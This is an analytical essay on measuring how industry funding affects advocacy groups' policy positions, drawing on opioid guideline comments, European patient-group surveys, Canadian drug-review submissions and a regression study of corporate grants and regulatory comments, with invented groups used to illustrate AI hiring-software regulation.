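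According to Cleveland Clinic's account of the survey, the 45% is the share of a group's *industry money* that came from drug, device and biotechnology companies, with the rest coming from other kinds of business. A group with 20% of its income from companies, and 45% of that from the drug sector, would get 9% of its income from the drug sector. Ozieranski and colleagues, in their UK matching study, mistakenly cite the 45% as a share of income. The 12% compares money from companies of every kind with the group's total funding. Khabsa and colleagues also noticed that the two figures have different denominators. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* applies the 12% only to groups that had some industry money, which would make it about 8% of all groups.

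In Rose's survey, 22 leaders (8%) said they felt pressure to conform to the interests of corporate donors. That percentage is of all respondents, including leaders of groups with no company money. If all 22 led company-funded groups, the rate among the 165 such groups would be 13%. Like the Australian interviews, these answers are better evidence that pressure exists than that it is rare.

A second measure is the share of a group's income that comes from its largest single funder. In *A “patient-industry complex”?*, Ozieranski, Janos and colleagues (2022) calculated both measures for UK patient groups, calling the whole industry's share "general dependency" and the top donor's share "company-specific dependency". They describe their results as minimums because both the companies and the groups leave payments out of their records.

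Concentration measures how evenly company money is spread among funders. In Poland, 33 companies paid €13.7 million to 273 groups between 2012 and 2020. The top ten recipients received 46.2% of the money, and 53.8% of the groups had only one company funder. In the UK in 2020, a group's largest single payment made up an average of 67.5% of its company money. These figures leave out other income, so they don't show how much a group depends on company money. If a group's only company sponsor provides 3% of its budget, its company funding is fully concentrated, but the group hardly depends on it.

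Dependence also varies with how easily a group could replace the money. A grant for a one-off conference can end without anyone losing a job, while money for salaries and rent is harder to do without. Khabsa and colleagues summarise a survey of people in European cancer policy, which found the most support for projects with several company sponsors and less for company money that covers core costs. Other funders may also be scarce. After Canada's federal government cut its support for patient groups in the mid-1990s, many of them turned to drug companies. Gentilini and Parvanova point out that few companies make drugs for any one rare disease, so a group for people with that disease has few alternatives.

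The length of a funding relationship can indicate how dependent a group is, since a group that has received the same grant for six years has probably hired people because of it. In Poland, nearly half of the funding links appeared in only one year. Links that lasted six years or more were only 7% of the total but carried 39% of the money.

Board ties give a company a say in the group's decisions, whatever share of the budget the company provides. In McCoy's study, 37 of the 104 large groups had at least one drug, device or biotechnology executive on the board, and in 12 of them the executive held a leadership position. ClearHealthCosts (2023) reports a higher figure, 74%, from a later study of the 50 American groups with the most revenue. That study counted past as well as present industry ties and covered larger groups. Groups' websites can also leave out such ties. In one study that Khabsa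 and colleagues describe, 13% of board members were current or former industry executives according to the groups' websites, but a search of LinkedIn put the share at 54%.

### One large funder or six small ones

These measures can rank the same two groups in opposite orders. Fair Shortlist gets $400,000 of its $1 million income from one seller of screening software (leaving aside the engineer and the unexplained gift). Hiring Watch, another invented group, also has an income of $1 million and gets $100,000 from each of six sellers. All seven companies oppose compulsory audits, and both groups get the rest of their income from members and from foundations with no stake in the rule.

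| Measure | Fair Shortlist | Hiring Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single funder's share of income | 40% | 10% |
| Number of company funders | 1 | 6 |
| Concentration of company money | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Share of income from funders who oppose audits | 40% | 60% |

The concentration figure is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the company money. For Hiring Watch that is 6 × (1/6)², or about 0.17. Hiring Watch looks safer on the first three measures, and for some purposes it is. If Hiring Watch criticises a corporate funder's product and that funder withdraws, the group loses a tenth of its income, while Fair Shortlist would lose 40%.

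A comment in favour of compulsory audits is different, because it would annoy all six sellers. The size of the difference depends on how likely each seller is to withdraw and whether they decide separately. Either group would have to lay off staff if it lost 40% of its income, and Hiring Watch would lose at least that much if four or more of its funders left.

| Chance that any one seller withdraws | Fair Shortlist loses at least 40% | Hiring Watch loses at least 40%, sellers deciding separately | Hiring Watch loses 60%, sellers deciding together |
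|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Having six funders protects Hiring Watch well when the sellers hardly care about the question. The protection disappears once the chance of withdrawal passes about 0.65, which could easily happen with a rule that threatens the sellers' main product. If the sellers decide together, for example through a trade association, Hiring Watch is as likely as Fair Shortlist to lose its company money, and it would lose more.

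The last row of the first table requires a judgement about what each funder wants. In medicine, Gentilini and Parvanova checked whether each company had a drug on the market or in development for the disease that a group worked on. About 90% of the money went to groups whose disease matched one of the funder's drugs. That method shows whether a company has a commercial interest, but not which side of a particular rule it is on. To determine that for the audit rule, an official would need the companies' own comments. If two of Hiring Watch's six funders also sold auditing services and wanted the rule, only 40% of its income would come from opponents, and 20% would come from companies on the other side.

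Replacement funding can change the comparison again. A foundation might promise to give Fair Shortlist $150,000 if the software company leaves, which would limit the gap in its budget to 25%. Hiring Watch has no such promise, so its gap would be 60%.

Rules based on each company's funding separately miss this. Until September 2017, the Canadian body that reviewed cancer drugs excluded patient groups that had only one company funder or got more than half their revenue from one company. In *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (2019), Lexchin recommended bringing the rule back. Under the Canadian rule, the agency would have to exclude Fair Shortlist, which has a single company funder, and accept Hiring Watch, even though it gets a larger share of its income from opponents of the audit rule. A limit on the combined share of income from funders with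 the same interest would exclude both groups if set below 40%, but only Hiring Watch if set at 50%.

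## Testing whether a group's positions follow its funders

A group that gets most of its income from companies may still tell officials what its members need. To test whether groups' positions follow their funders, an analyst has to compare funded groups with similar unfunded groups on the same question. Most mistakes happen before the calculation, when the analyst chooses the question and decides which groups to count.

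### How to make the comparison

The analyst starts with an issue on which the funder and the people the group represents want different things. If they want the same thing, funded and unfunded groups will probably agree, and comparing them will not show whether funding affects their positions. A company's comments usually reveal what it wants. It is harder to establish what the people affected want, and the evidence should not come from the groups being tested. The rule on compulsory audits would be a suitable issue for testing Fair Shortlist if a survey found that rejected applicants wanted the audits, which the group's funder opposes.

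The analyst then lists every group that took a position, including those with no company funding, whose positions indicate what such groups tend to say without it. One person removes names and funders from the comments, because a reader who knows that a software company pays Fair Shortlist might read a lukewarm sentence as opposition to audits. Two others separately sort the comments into categories such as "supports" and "opposes", using rules written in advance. Someone else traces the funding, preferably in company records as well as the groups' own, because counting funded groups as unfunded tends to hide a real difference between the two.

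Finally, the analyst compares the share of each side that took the funder's position and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. In AI policy, the analyst also has to record what each group's own funder wanted on issues where AI companies disagree, such as California's SB 1047.

### Opioid makers and a prescribing guideline

In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline that discouraged doctors from prescribing opioid painkillers for chronic pain. Opioid makers stood to lose sales. In a 2017 research letter in JAMA Internal Medicine, Lin and colleagues examined the comments that 158 organisations had sent on the draft guideline. Earlier press investigations had mostly looked at particular groups. Barbara Mintzes, a drug policy researcher who later worked on the review by Fabbri and colleagues, is quoted in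 Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors’ Groups Blocked Opioid Reform* calling Lin and colleagues' approach more systematic because it covers every group that made a submission.

About 80% of the organisations, which included doctors' associations and patient groups, supported the CDC guideline. Among the 45 with money from opioid makers, 62% supported it, ProPublica reports. The other 38% opposed it, compared with 6% of organisations without industry funding, according to Medical Xpress (2017). None of the 45 mentioned the money in its comments, and the CDC had not asked about it.

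The size of the gap depends on the comparison group. It is about 32 points when the comparison is with organisations that had no industry money, 6% of which opposed the guideline. It falls to about 25 points when the comparison is with all 113 organisations without opioid money, because the totals imply that about 15 of them, or 13%, opposed it. This rate is higher than 6% presumably because some of the 113 took money from other health companies.

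Fabbri and colleagues obtained separate figures for the patient groups from Lin's team:

| Patient groups | Supported the guideline | Did not support it | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No industry funding | 15 | 2 | 88% |
| Funded by opioid makers | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The difference is 44 percentage points. With so few groups, the analyst needs to know how often a gap this large would arise if funding and position were unrelated. Fisher's exact test calculates this by counting combinations. Seven of the 26 groups did not support the guideline, and there are 657,800 ways to pick seven groups out of 26. In 18,600 of them, at least five of the seven are among the nine groups with opioid money, as happened here. Dividing 18,600 by 657,800 gives a probability, or p-value, of 0.028.

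The standard two-sided version of the test also counts results in the opposite direction that are no more likely than the actual one. There are none here, so the figure stays at 0.028. Another common method doubles it, which gives 0.057. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is significant by the first method but not the second. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 to 71 points. The patient groups' figures therefore suggest that funded groups were less supportive, but leave the size of the difference very uncertain.

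### What the critics' objections change

Advocates for people with chronic pain attacked the study as soon as it appeared. In *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study*, Anson pointed out that one of its authors, Andrew Kolodny, had founded a group that campaigned against opioid prescribing and, by Anson's account, helped draft the guideline. Another author, Caleb Alexander, had received $668 from a drug company that makes an antipsychotic sometimes prescribed for pain. Pacific Standard reported that Alexander and Kolodny had also written to the CDC to declare their "unqualified support" for the guideline. Researchers with such clear views might read ambiguous comments in ways that suit them, so it would be worth having outsiders repeat the coding. Their views would affect much less how they classified a group that flatly rejected the guideline.

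Stephen Ziegler, a retired professor of public policy who consults for government and the drug industry, complains in *CDC Guidelines Study* that Lin's team did not clearly explain what counted as opposition when coding the comments. The team used four categories, from "supportive" to "not supportive". For about 6% of comments, one reader chose supportive and the other not supportive, and a third reader decided. At that rate, one or two of the 26 patient groups would have had a disputed code. Moving one funded group from opposition to support would raise the p-value from 0.028 to 0.14, and moving one unfunded group from support to opposition would raise it to 0.08. Ziegler's objection is therefore serious for the patient groups, but less so for the full sample, where one comment matters less.

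Anson also objects that the study counted any payment from an opioid maker, however small. Alexander agreed that the method was "somewhat imprecise". But if small payments have no effect, counting them would make funded groups look more like unfunded ones, so it doesn't explain the gap. It does mean the study cannot show how much money it takes to have an effect.

Nearly two-thirds of the organisations with opioid money supported the guideline, but support was much higher among organisations without industry money. The first figure therefore doesn't disprove the researchers' theory, contrary to Anson's claim. It still shows the risk of judging a single group by its funding. An official who assumed that every patient group with opioid money opposed the guideline would have been wrong about four of the nine.

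Groups could also have opposed the guideline for reasons unrelated to money. Ziegler lists ten, including secretive drafting, a comment period that was at first less than 24 hours, and strong recommendations based on weak evidence. Unfunded groups could have objected on the same grounds, so these reasons explain the gap only if they mattered more to funded groups. They may well have, because a group for people in chronic pain has more reason than most to worry about limits on painkillers, and opioid makers have more reason to fund such a group. Alexander told Anson that the study "was not designed for causal inference".

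Richard Samp of the Washington Legal Foundation, which had threatened to sue the CDC over the guideline, argued that commenters with a point of view do not have a conflict of interest and that every citizen has a right to comment. This objection doesn't affect the numbers. Lin's team had called for commenters to disclose their funding, which would not stop anyone from commenting.

The most serious difficulty is that the test is meant to use a question on which patients and funders want different things, and it is not clear that all pain patients wanted this guideline. Opioid overdoses had killed nearly 29,000 Americans in the year before the draft, so many patients had a strong interest in more careful prescribing. But the American Medical Association, the country's main doctors' organisation, later called for changes to the guideline. *Time to revamp CDC’s problematic 2016 opioid Rx guideline*,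 a news item by O'Reilly for the association, describes the guideline as devastating for patients with pain. The CDC eventually revised it after reports of abrupt dose cuts, withdrawal and suicide, according to Anson's *How CDC Will Evaluate the Impact of Its Opioid Guidelines*. The U.S. Pain Foundation described similar harms when it commented on the revised draft.

Some of the groups that opposed the guideline may therefore have been right about what their members needed. The American Cancer Society's lobbying arm opposed the draft and counted three opioid makers among its "Corporate Heroes". A former lobbyist for the group said it worried that cancer patients would lose access to their medicines. Lin's figures are evidence that positions correlated with funding. They would be evidence of capture only if one could show that the guideline was good for those members.

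### A European survey with different answers to related questions

In 2010 and 2011, drug companies in Europe were lobbying for permission to give information about prescription medicines directly to patients. Health Action International Europe, a nonprofit that promotes the rational use of medicines, surveyed patient and consumer groups about the proposal. According to Public Citizen, a US consumer group, 23 groups, including Health Action International itself, were eligible to join the European drug regulator's working group for patients and consumers. The survey covered the other 22, and 12 took part.

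The answers in the review by Fabbri and colleagues come from 11 groups:

| Proposal | Funded groups in favour | Unfunded groups in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A larger role for companies in informing patients | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Broadcast advertising | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Brand names in disease-awareness advertising | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

All six funded groups favoured the first proposal, and none of the five unfunded groups did. If funding and position were unrelated, the chance that the six groups in favour would be exactly the funded ones would be 1 in 462. There was almost no difference between funded and unfunded groups on the other two proposals, which most groups of both kinds opposed. Prescrire's *Pharmaceutical companies and patient groups* (2011), an article from a French drug bulletin, describes a similar pattern. Most groups, funded or not, opposed companies sending out information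 that nobody had requested. Most funded groups would allow companies to provide information that patients ask for, while most unfunded groups would not.

Funded groups did not back everything that might have helped drug companies. Perhaps broadcast advertising was so unpopular that even a group anxious to please its funders would not defend it, or perhaps funded groups sincerely saw a difference between answering patients' questions and advertising to them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but the mixed answers are a good reason to choose the main question before seeing the results. Someone who chose it afterwards could cite the first row as evidence that money matters enormously, or the second as evidence that it doesn't matter at all.

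The missing groups are a bigger problem than the choice of question. A longer article in Prescrire (2011) reports that ten of the 22 groups refused to take part and that most of the ten had drug company money. Perhaps the funded groups that replied were those most comfortable defending the companies' position. In the worst case, all ten were funded and all opposed the larger role. Six of 16 funded groups would then support it, compared with none of the five unfunded groups, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). This is unlikely, but a survey of public comments would avoid the problem because groups cannot opt out of having their published comments counted.

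### Looking for what groups leave out

A tally of support and opposition misses a group that takes no position but gives its members a one-sided account. Jørgensen and a colleague looked for such accounts in a 2004 study of 16 groups' websites on breast cancer screening. Screening can cause false alarms and find cancers that would never have caused harm, which may lead to unnecessary treatment. The researchers listed 17 pieces of information about mammography, including these harms, and counted how many each website gave.

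Fabbri and colleagues report an average of 3.7 items for groups with industry funding and 10 for groups without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1) because there were so few groups and the scores varied so much within each set. Khabsa and colleagues summarise the same study more firmly, writing that all the groups with industry support presented biased information while those without it questioned the value of screening. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that funded groups probably left out more, though a few unusual websites could account for much of the difference.

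This method could work well for AI. For example, an analyst could list the known problems with hiring software, such as discrimination and unexplained rejections, and count how many each group's guide for applicants mentions. The analyst should write the list before reading the guides and have someone who doesn't know how the groups are funded do the counting.

### When nearly every group agrees

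For *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views*, Joel Lexchin and a retired family doctor read extracts from patient groups' submissions to the agency that advises Canada's public drug plans, without knowing what company money each group had declared. They classified each view of the drug as positive, neutral or negative. Two of the 268 submissions in the main comparison were negative.

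| Company money the group declared | Positive views | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| From the company selling the drug | 191 of 216 | 88% |
| Only from other drug companies | 29 of 29 | 100% |
| None | 22 of 23 | 96% |

Positions here had no visible connection with funding, and the groups without company money were, if anything, slightly more positive. Lexchin suggests that groups may make submissions mainly when they feel strongly that a drug would help their members. This was also a poor issue for detecting a conflict, because patients and the seller both want the public plans to pay. And if 96% of unfunded submissions are positive, the share of positive funded submissions can be at most four percentage points higher, even if the money influences every one of them.

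Other features of the study might hide a difference. The two readers agreed only moderately in their first classifications, mostly because they differed on what counted as neutral. Groups could make up to 15 submissions each, and praise for 15 drugs from one group is weaker evidence than praise from 15 separate groups. The funding data came from the groups' own declarations, which Lexchin later found to be incomplete and inconsistent, so some submissions in the "none" row may have come from funded groups. Even so, the study is good evidence against assuming that a patient group praises a drug because it is paid to, since groups without company money praised the drugs just as often.

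A smaller part of the study came closer to a fair test. It covered twenty submissions on cheaper near-copies of expensive biological drugs, where the maker of the original and the maker of the copy want opposite things. Views were far more varied, with five submissions positive, ten neutral and five negative. Eight submissions came from groups with money from the original's maker alone, and of these, two were positive, three neutral and three negative. Only one came from a group with money from the copy's maker alone, and one from a group with money from neither, which was too few to compare with the eight.

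The same difficulty affects a finding that looks more worrying. When the cancer drug review provisionally recommended against paying for a drug, groups with money from its maker disagreed in 17 of 19 cases. They fully or partly accepted 48 of 51 recommendations to pay. Groups that wanted to please the maker would be expected to respond this way, but so would groups that wanted the drug. Comments from groups without money from the maker could have helped to tell the two apart, but there were only ten, too few to analyse.

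### Counting only the groups on one side

The most common error in this field is counting how many of a proposal's supporters or opponents receive company money and treating a high number as evidence that the money affects their positions. Public Citizen has published two such counts about Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities.

In 2016 the government proposed testing new ways of paying for drugs that doctors administer, to give doctors less reason to choose the most expensive ones. A Public Citizen report by Rick Claypool that year found that 110 of the 147 patient groups opposing the plan, or 75%, had received drug industry funding. *Patient Groups, Big Pharma & Medicare Price Negotiation* (Knievel and Claypool, 2026) found that at least 54 of the 74 signatories of a letter supporting the EPIC Act had financial or partnership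 ties to drug companies. The bill would delay Medicare's lower negotiated prices for many drugs by four years.

Knievel and Claypool give that share as 74%, but 54 divided by 74 is 73.0%. Another of their percentages has a larger error. They found corporate ties of some kind for 64 of the 74 signatories and none for the other ten. Combining signatories from the same organisation reduced the total to 70, and they report that 64 of these, or 91%, had corporate ties. But the ten without ties appear to be separate organisations, so all ten should remain among the 70. That leaves 60 with ties, or 86%.

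Even the correct percentages, 73% and 75%, do not show that funded groups were more likely than others to take the industry's side. In Rose's survey, 67% of all patient groups had company money, as did 83% of the large groups in McCoy's study. A random selection of groups would therefore have included about the same share with company ties as the groups that signed the letters.

To see what is missing, suppose that another 147 patient groups had a view on the 2016 plan and did not oppose it. The number of those with drug company money could change the conclusion completely:

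| Funded groups among the 147 that did not oppose | Funded groups that opposed | Unfunded groups that opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 110 of 150 (73%) | 37 of 144 (26%) |
| 110 | 110 of 220 (50%) | 37 of 74 (50%) |
| 135 | 110 of 245 (45%) | 37 of 49 (76%) |

All three rows contain the same 110 funded opponents, so Public Citizen's count is consistent with each of them. In the top row, funded groups were much more likely than unfunded groups to oppose the plan. In the middle row, both were equally likely to oppose it, and in the bottom row, funded groups were less likely to. An analyst would have to look up the funding of groups that supported the plan, or of similar groups that stayed out of the dispute, to choose between the rows.

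Knievel and Claypool also write that industry funding tends to make groups more sympathetic to industry positions. That may be true, but their count cannot show it. Their report also says that the Global Coalition on Aging, whose members include Pfizer, Novartis and Eli Lilly, organised the letter. Several signatories were parts of the same organisation. This gives officials good reason not to treat the letter as 74 separate judgements, regardless of what share of all patient groups receives company money.

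Figures on AI company funding are easy to misread without knowing how common that funding is. For example, if eight of the ten nonprofits opposing a bill had money from AI companies, that would be striking if only two in ten of all nonprofits working on AI had such money, but unremarkable if eight in ten did.

### Why reviewers have so little confidence in the evidence

Only four of the 26 studies that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed covered company funding and what patient groups say: the opioid, European and mammography comparisons and Public Citizen's 2016 count. They concluded that funded groups generally favoured their sponsors' interests, but rated the certainty of this evidence "very low", the lowest of the four grades in GRADE, a standard system for judging medical evidence. This grade means the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimate.

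Under GRADE, observational studies usually start at "low", the second-lowest grade, because the groups being compared may differ in many other ways. Fabbri and colleagues lowered the rating for policy positions to "very low" because the studies included so few groups. That rating covers 37 groups, 26 from the opioid comparison and 11 from the European one, and they judged one of the two studies to be low quality. The rating excludes Public Citizen's count because it had no unfunded groups for comparison. The mammography study, which covered 16 groups, received a separate rating of "very low".

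Each study also covered a single controversy, so even a precise result might not apply to other issues. Fabbri and colleagues warn that the figures could be the same if companies simply chose to fund groups that were already friendly to them.

Larger samples would at least reduce the uncertainty about the size of the gap. Suppose that 80% of unfunded groups support a rule and 60% of funded ones do. An analyst would need about 80 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few AI consultations are likely to attract 160 civil society groups with clear positions and traceable funding. The analyst would probably have to combine several consultations, choosing the issues in advance and allowing for groups that appear more than once.

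## Telling influence apart from the choice of friendly groups

A study of several AI consultations might find that company-funded groups agree with the companies that fund them much more often than other groups do. That result could come from influence or selection, and an official reading Fair Shortlist's comment on compulsory audits would want to know which. If the money changed the comment, the comment is a poor guide to what job applicants need. If the company picked a group that already opposed audits, the comment is sincere, and the official mainly needs to hear from the groups that the company passed over.

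Researchers have tried to tell influence apart from the choice of friendly groups by studying the timing of the funding and documents that companies and groups never meant to publish.

### Comparing a company and a group with themselves

Bertrand and colleagues studied timing in US rule-making from 2003 to 2016. They began with 1,397 large American companies that had appeared on the Fortune 500 and S&P 500 lists, and found charitable foundations for 532 of them. They matched the grants above $5,000 on the foundations' tax forms with 16,008 comments from companies and 52,488 from nonprofits that had received at least one grant.

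On average, about 10% of a company's comments were on rules that a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on. That figure cannot separate influence from selection, because a bank and a housing charity will both comment on mortgage rules whether or not the bank funds the charity.

The solution is to compare each pair of company and nonprofit only with itself, in years with and without a grant. Suppose the software company funded Fair Shortlist in six of the last ten years. The two commented on the same rule in three of the six years with a grant and two of the four years without one, so the rate was 50% either way. A second group, which opposes all screening software, never got a grant and commented on the same rule as the company in one year out of ten. If an analyst pools the two groups, the rate is 50% in years with a grant and 3 out of 14, or 21%, in years without one. This 29-point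 gap comes entirely from the company's choice of group, and it disappears when the analyst compares Fair Shortlist only with itself.

Bertrand and colleagues did this for about 122 million combinations of company, nonprofit and year, using a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form it is:

Y(f,g,t) = β × Grant(f,g,t) + Pair(f,g) + Year(t) + Error(f,g,t)

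Here f is a company, g a nonprofit and t a year. Y is 1 if the two commented on at least one of the same rules that year, and 0 otherwise. Grant is 1 if the company's foundation gave the nonprofit money in that year or the year before. Pair is a separate number for each pairing of a company and a nonprofit, and accounts for whatever stays the same between them, such as a shared interest in mortgages or a long relationship. Year accounts for anything that affected all pairs in a given year, such as a burst of new rules. Error is everything else. The number of interest is β, the extra chance that the two comment on the same rule when there has been a recent grant.

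The researchers ran the regression in four versions, each of which held different things constant:

| What the comparison holds constant | Extra chance of commenting on the same rule after a recent grant (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.167 |
| Year, company and nonprofit, each separately | 0.727 |
| Year, and each pair of company and nonprofit | 0.133 |
| Each pair, and how active each company and each nonprofit was each year | 0.080 |

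The gap in the third row, which compares years within the same pair, is nearly nine-tenths smaller than the gap in the first. Most of the raw link between grants and comments therefore comes from lasting ties between particular companies and groups, as one would expect if companies choose friendly groups. But the within-pair comparison may also remove some lasting influence. If a company funds a group every year, there are no grant-free years for comparison, and the Pair term absorbs any steady effect of the money.

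The third row is the source of the study's best-known result, that a company and a nonprofit are 76% more likely to comment on the same rule after a recent grant. The estimated increase is 0.133 percentage points, which is 76% of the average rate of 0.175%. The strictest version gives 46%. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* repeats the 76% as the effect of receiving a donation, but the 0.175% is an average over all possible pairs of companies and nonprofits, most of which had nothing to do with each other.

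The first row implies a rate of about 1.34% for pairs with a recent grant. Without the extra 0.133 points, the rate would have been about 1.21%, so a grant was associated with a rise of roughly 11% for the pairs that had one. This is an approximation, because pairs with occasional grants may differ from pairs with steady ones, but it gives a more realistic idea of what one grant does than the 76% figure.

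The timing of the grants supports the idea that they matter. The researchers knew only the year of each comment, so a grant from the same year might have come after it. When they separated same-year grants from those made the year before, the earlier grants strongly predicted shared comments and the same-year grants did so only weakly. The researchers also tested grants made the year after a comment. If a growing common interest explained both the money and the comments, these later grants should have predicted comments too. In the strictest version of the analysis they did not, which also counts against the idea that companies usually reward groups afterwards.

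In the same study, a nonprofit was 3 to 5.5 times more likely to comment on a rule if one of its donors had commented on it. The test counted gifts from any year between 2003 and 2016, including gifts made after the comment, and companies could produce the same pattern just by funding groups in their own field. The figure therefore does not by itself show influence, although Stanford Social Innovation Review cites it as a sign that influence is pervasive.

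### Whether the comments become more alike

Two organisations can comment on the same rule and disagree about it, so the researchers also compared the texts. They used latent semantic analysis, which turns each comment into a list of numbers based on its words. The method gives more weight to words that appear in few other comments and accounts for which words tend to occur together. If u and v are the lists for two comments, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between u and v, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is close to 1 when the comments use much the same vocabulary.

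Comments from a company and a nonprofit it had recently funded were more alike than the same pair's comments at other times, by 6.1% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much similarity normally varies between such comments). The difference is small, and the evidence for it is not strong, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 13%, so the true difference could be zero. Other versions of the comparison gave between 3.2% and 6.5%. One of them looked only at cases with the same agency, industry and type of nonprofit, to test more directly whether a group changes its position on a given subject.

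Comments that use similar words may still take opposite positions. To check this, Bertrand and colleagues counted the negative words in each comment and tested whether companies and their recent grantees differed in how negative they were. They found no sign that grantees were using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, or that a grant brought the two closer in tone. The measure is crude, since a group that calls a rule dangerously weak and a company that calls it ruinously strict would both use many negative words.

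The study gives fairly strong evidence that grants affect when groups comment, but much weaker evidence that they affect what groups say. For AI policy, the effect on what groups say matters more, because a group that works on AI full time would probably comment on a major AI rule even without a grant.

### What happens in the final rule

Bertrand and colleagues also compared each company's comment with the agency's discussion of the comments, published with the final rule. The discussion was closer to a company's comment when a recent grantee of that company had commented on the same rule. The difference was 16% of a standard deviation, or 11% after correcting for each organisation's usual writing style. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited these companies by name about 33% more often. Across all agencies, the citation estimates were much smaller, and some were not statistically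 significant.

The researchers checked whether lobbying explained the result, since a company that recruits nonprofits may also hire lobbyists to talk to the agency. Controlling for estimated lobbying spending barely changed the result. But spending is an incomplete measure of effort. A company probably works hardest on the rules that matter most to it, and may then both write a better comment and seek out more allies. The agency could be responding mainly to the better comment.

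An agency can also discuss an argument at length to reject it. The researchers did not compare comments with the binding text of the rule, because its legal wording is too different from the language of comments. They conclude that the company at least seems to get more of the regulator's attention, and the data do not support a much stronger claim.

### The benign reading, and what the tests leave open

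Bertrand and colleagues accept that their results also fit a more benign explanation, in which companies help sympathetic groups to comment. The Pair term controls for any lasting sympathy between a company and a group, but not for agreement on one particular rule.

The researchers doubt that companies could aim their grants so precisely. Similarity increased after a grant even within narrow sets of issues, so for targeting to explain the pattern, a company would have to find a moment of unusual agreement each time. This doubt is reasonable, but other parts of the paper make such targeting look feasible. Large companies employ people in Washington who follow agencies daily and mobilise allies when they expect a rule. These staff could use the agency's timetable to decide when to make a grant. A nonprofit might also apply for money because it already planned to comment.

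The tests make some explanations unlikely. A long-standing friendly relationship between a company and a nonprofit cannot explain the change within pairs, and a busy year for either one cannot explain the result of the strictest test. But no test in the study can distinguish a group that changed its position because of the money from one that a company funded when their views already aligned.

Similarity also does not show who borrowed from whom. The comment from the Greenlining Institute, a housing and credit nonprofit, resembled that of its donor Bank of America. Greenlining's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann, told Chicago Booth that she regards such resemblances as a success for the group, which advises banks on how to serve poorer communities and urges them to adopt its views. Greenlining also denies that funding has ever affected its advocacy. One way to test Greenlining's explanation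 of the resemblance would be to check whether the shared arguments appeared first in its own publications or in the bank's.

Money missing from the data could also bias the results. The researchers could trace only grants from company foundations, not gifts made directly by companies or personally by executives, which they think a company with something to hide would prefer. Some "grant-free" years may therefore have included company money, which would tend to make the effect of grants look smaller.

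The link between grants and shared comments was stronger in industries where a few companies have most of the revenue, as they do in the market for the most advanced AI models. It seemed weaker for nonprofits that specialise in research or policy, which include many of those working on AI, but the evidence for that difference was marginal.

### The dentists and other changes of position

A single group's change of position can seem more convincing than a regression. In the best-known case, a children's dentists' association softened its wording on soft drinks around the time of a gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation. The gift supposedly had no conditions. If so, there would be no contract or written demand to find, but the dentists could still have wanted to avoid embarrassing a generous donor.

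By itself the case is weak evidence. New research might have made the dentists more cautious, or a different person might have written the later statement. A researcher could check whether dental associations without soft drink money changed their wording in the same years, and whether the funded association's wording had started to soften before anyone discussed a gift.

Cases like this also attract attention because the position changed. Bertrand and colleagues cite a count of 95 national health organisations that took money from Coca-Cola or PepsiCo between 2011 and 2015. If one group in twenty softened its position on sugary drinks over a few years for unrelated reasons, about five of the 95 would have done so. People would write about those five as striking examples of company influence and would not write about the other 90.

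Soft drink money also reached groups with no known change of position. When New York City tried to ban large sugary drinks, the local branch of the NAACP and the Hispanic Federation argued in court that the ban would hit minorities hardest. Both groups had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The judge who struck down the ban cited their briefs. Without an earlier statement from either group, we can't tell whether the companies changed the groups' views or funded groups that already agreed with them.

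Evidence from inside a group can reveal motives that its public statements do not. GLAAD, a gay rights organisation, endorsed AT&T's merger with T-Mobile. After the press reported the endorsement and GLAAD's funding from AT&T, its president and six board members resigned. The Florida NAACP sent regulators text written by Florida Power and Light as its own in the same year that the company's gifts to it doubled. Its director later said it had been clear that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the electricity companies. Few recipients are this frank about their motives, and comparing dates or wording cannot show them directly.

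### What the opioid papers show

The richest inside evidence concerns groups for people in pain. In February 2018 Senator Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, released a report on payments to such groups from five opioid makers. According to Associated Press' *Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic* (2018), the groups then promoted the drugs' use, but some of the companies replied that they had set no conditions and forced nobody to advocate for their products. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, gave the most, more than $4 million. In The Washington Times (2018), Purdue said its support included annual dues and "unrestricted grants".

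A group that receives an unrestricted grant can spend the money as it chooses, but it may still hope for another grant. Payment records cannot show whether that hope made any difference, so letters, drafts and emails are more useful evidence.

Many of these came out through a later, bipartisan inquiry. *Findings from the Investigation of Opioid Manufacturers' Financial Relationships* (Grassley and Wyden, 2020) identified about $65 million in payments from opioid makers and related companies to tax-exempt organisations, a wider category that includes medical associations. The two totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some payments twice. Purdue alone reported paying more than $18 million to a handful of organisations. Between 1997 and 2012 it gave about $3.6 million each to the American Pain Foundation and the Center for Practical Bioethics, and $3 million to the American Pain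 Society.

The American Pain Foundation's papers contain signs of both selection and influence. Its 1998 business plan stated that "most pain sufferers are under-medicated". The foundation also wanted fewer Americans to believe that it is easy to become addicted to pain medicine. It held these views from early on, and they suited opioid makers. But Purdue, an opioid maker, was its largest funder in those years, so there is no clear period before the funding to compare with its later positions.

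A 2007 document is better evidence of influence. The foundation and Purdue were drafting talking points that described the public's belief that opioids are addictive as a barrier to good care. A Purdue official suggested adding an "ethical message" about the duty to treat suffering. A foundation employee then wrote that she had changed the text to reflect the official's suggestions. The company changed what the foundation emphasized but not its position, so a before-and-after comparison of positions would have missed the influence.

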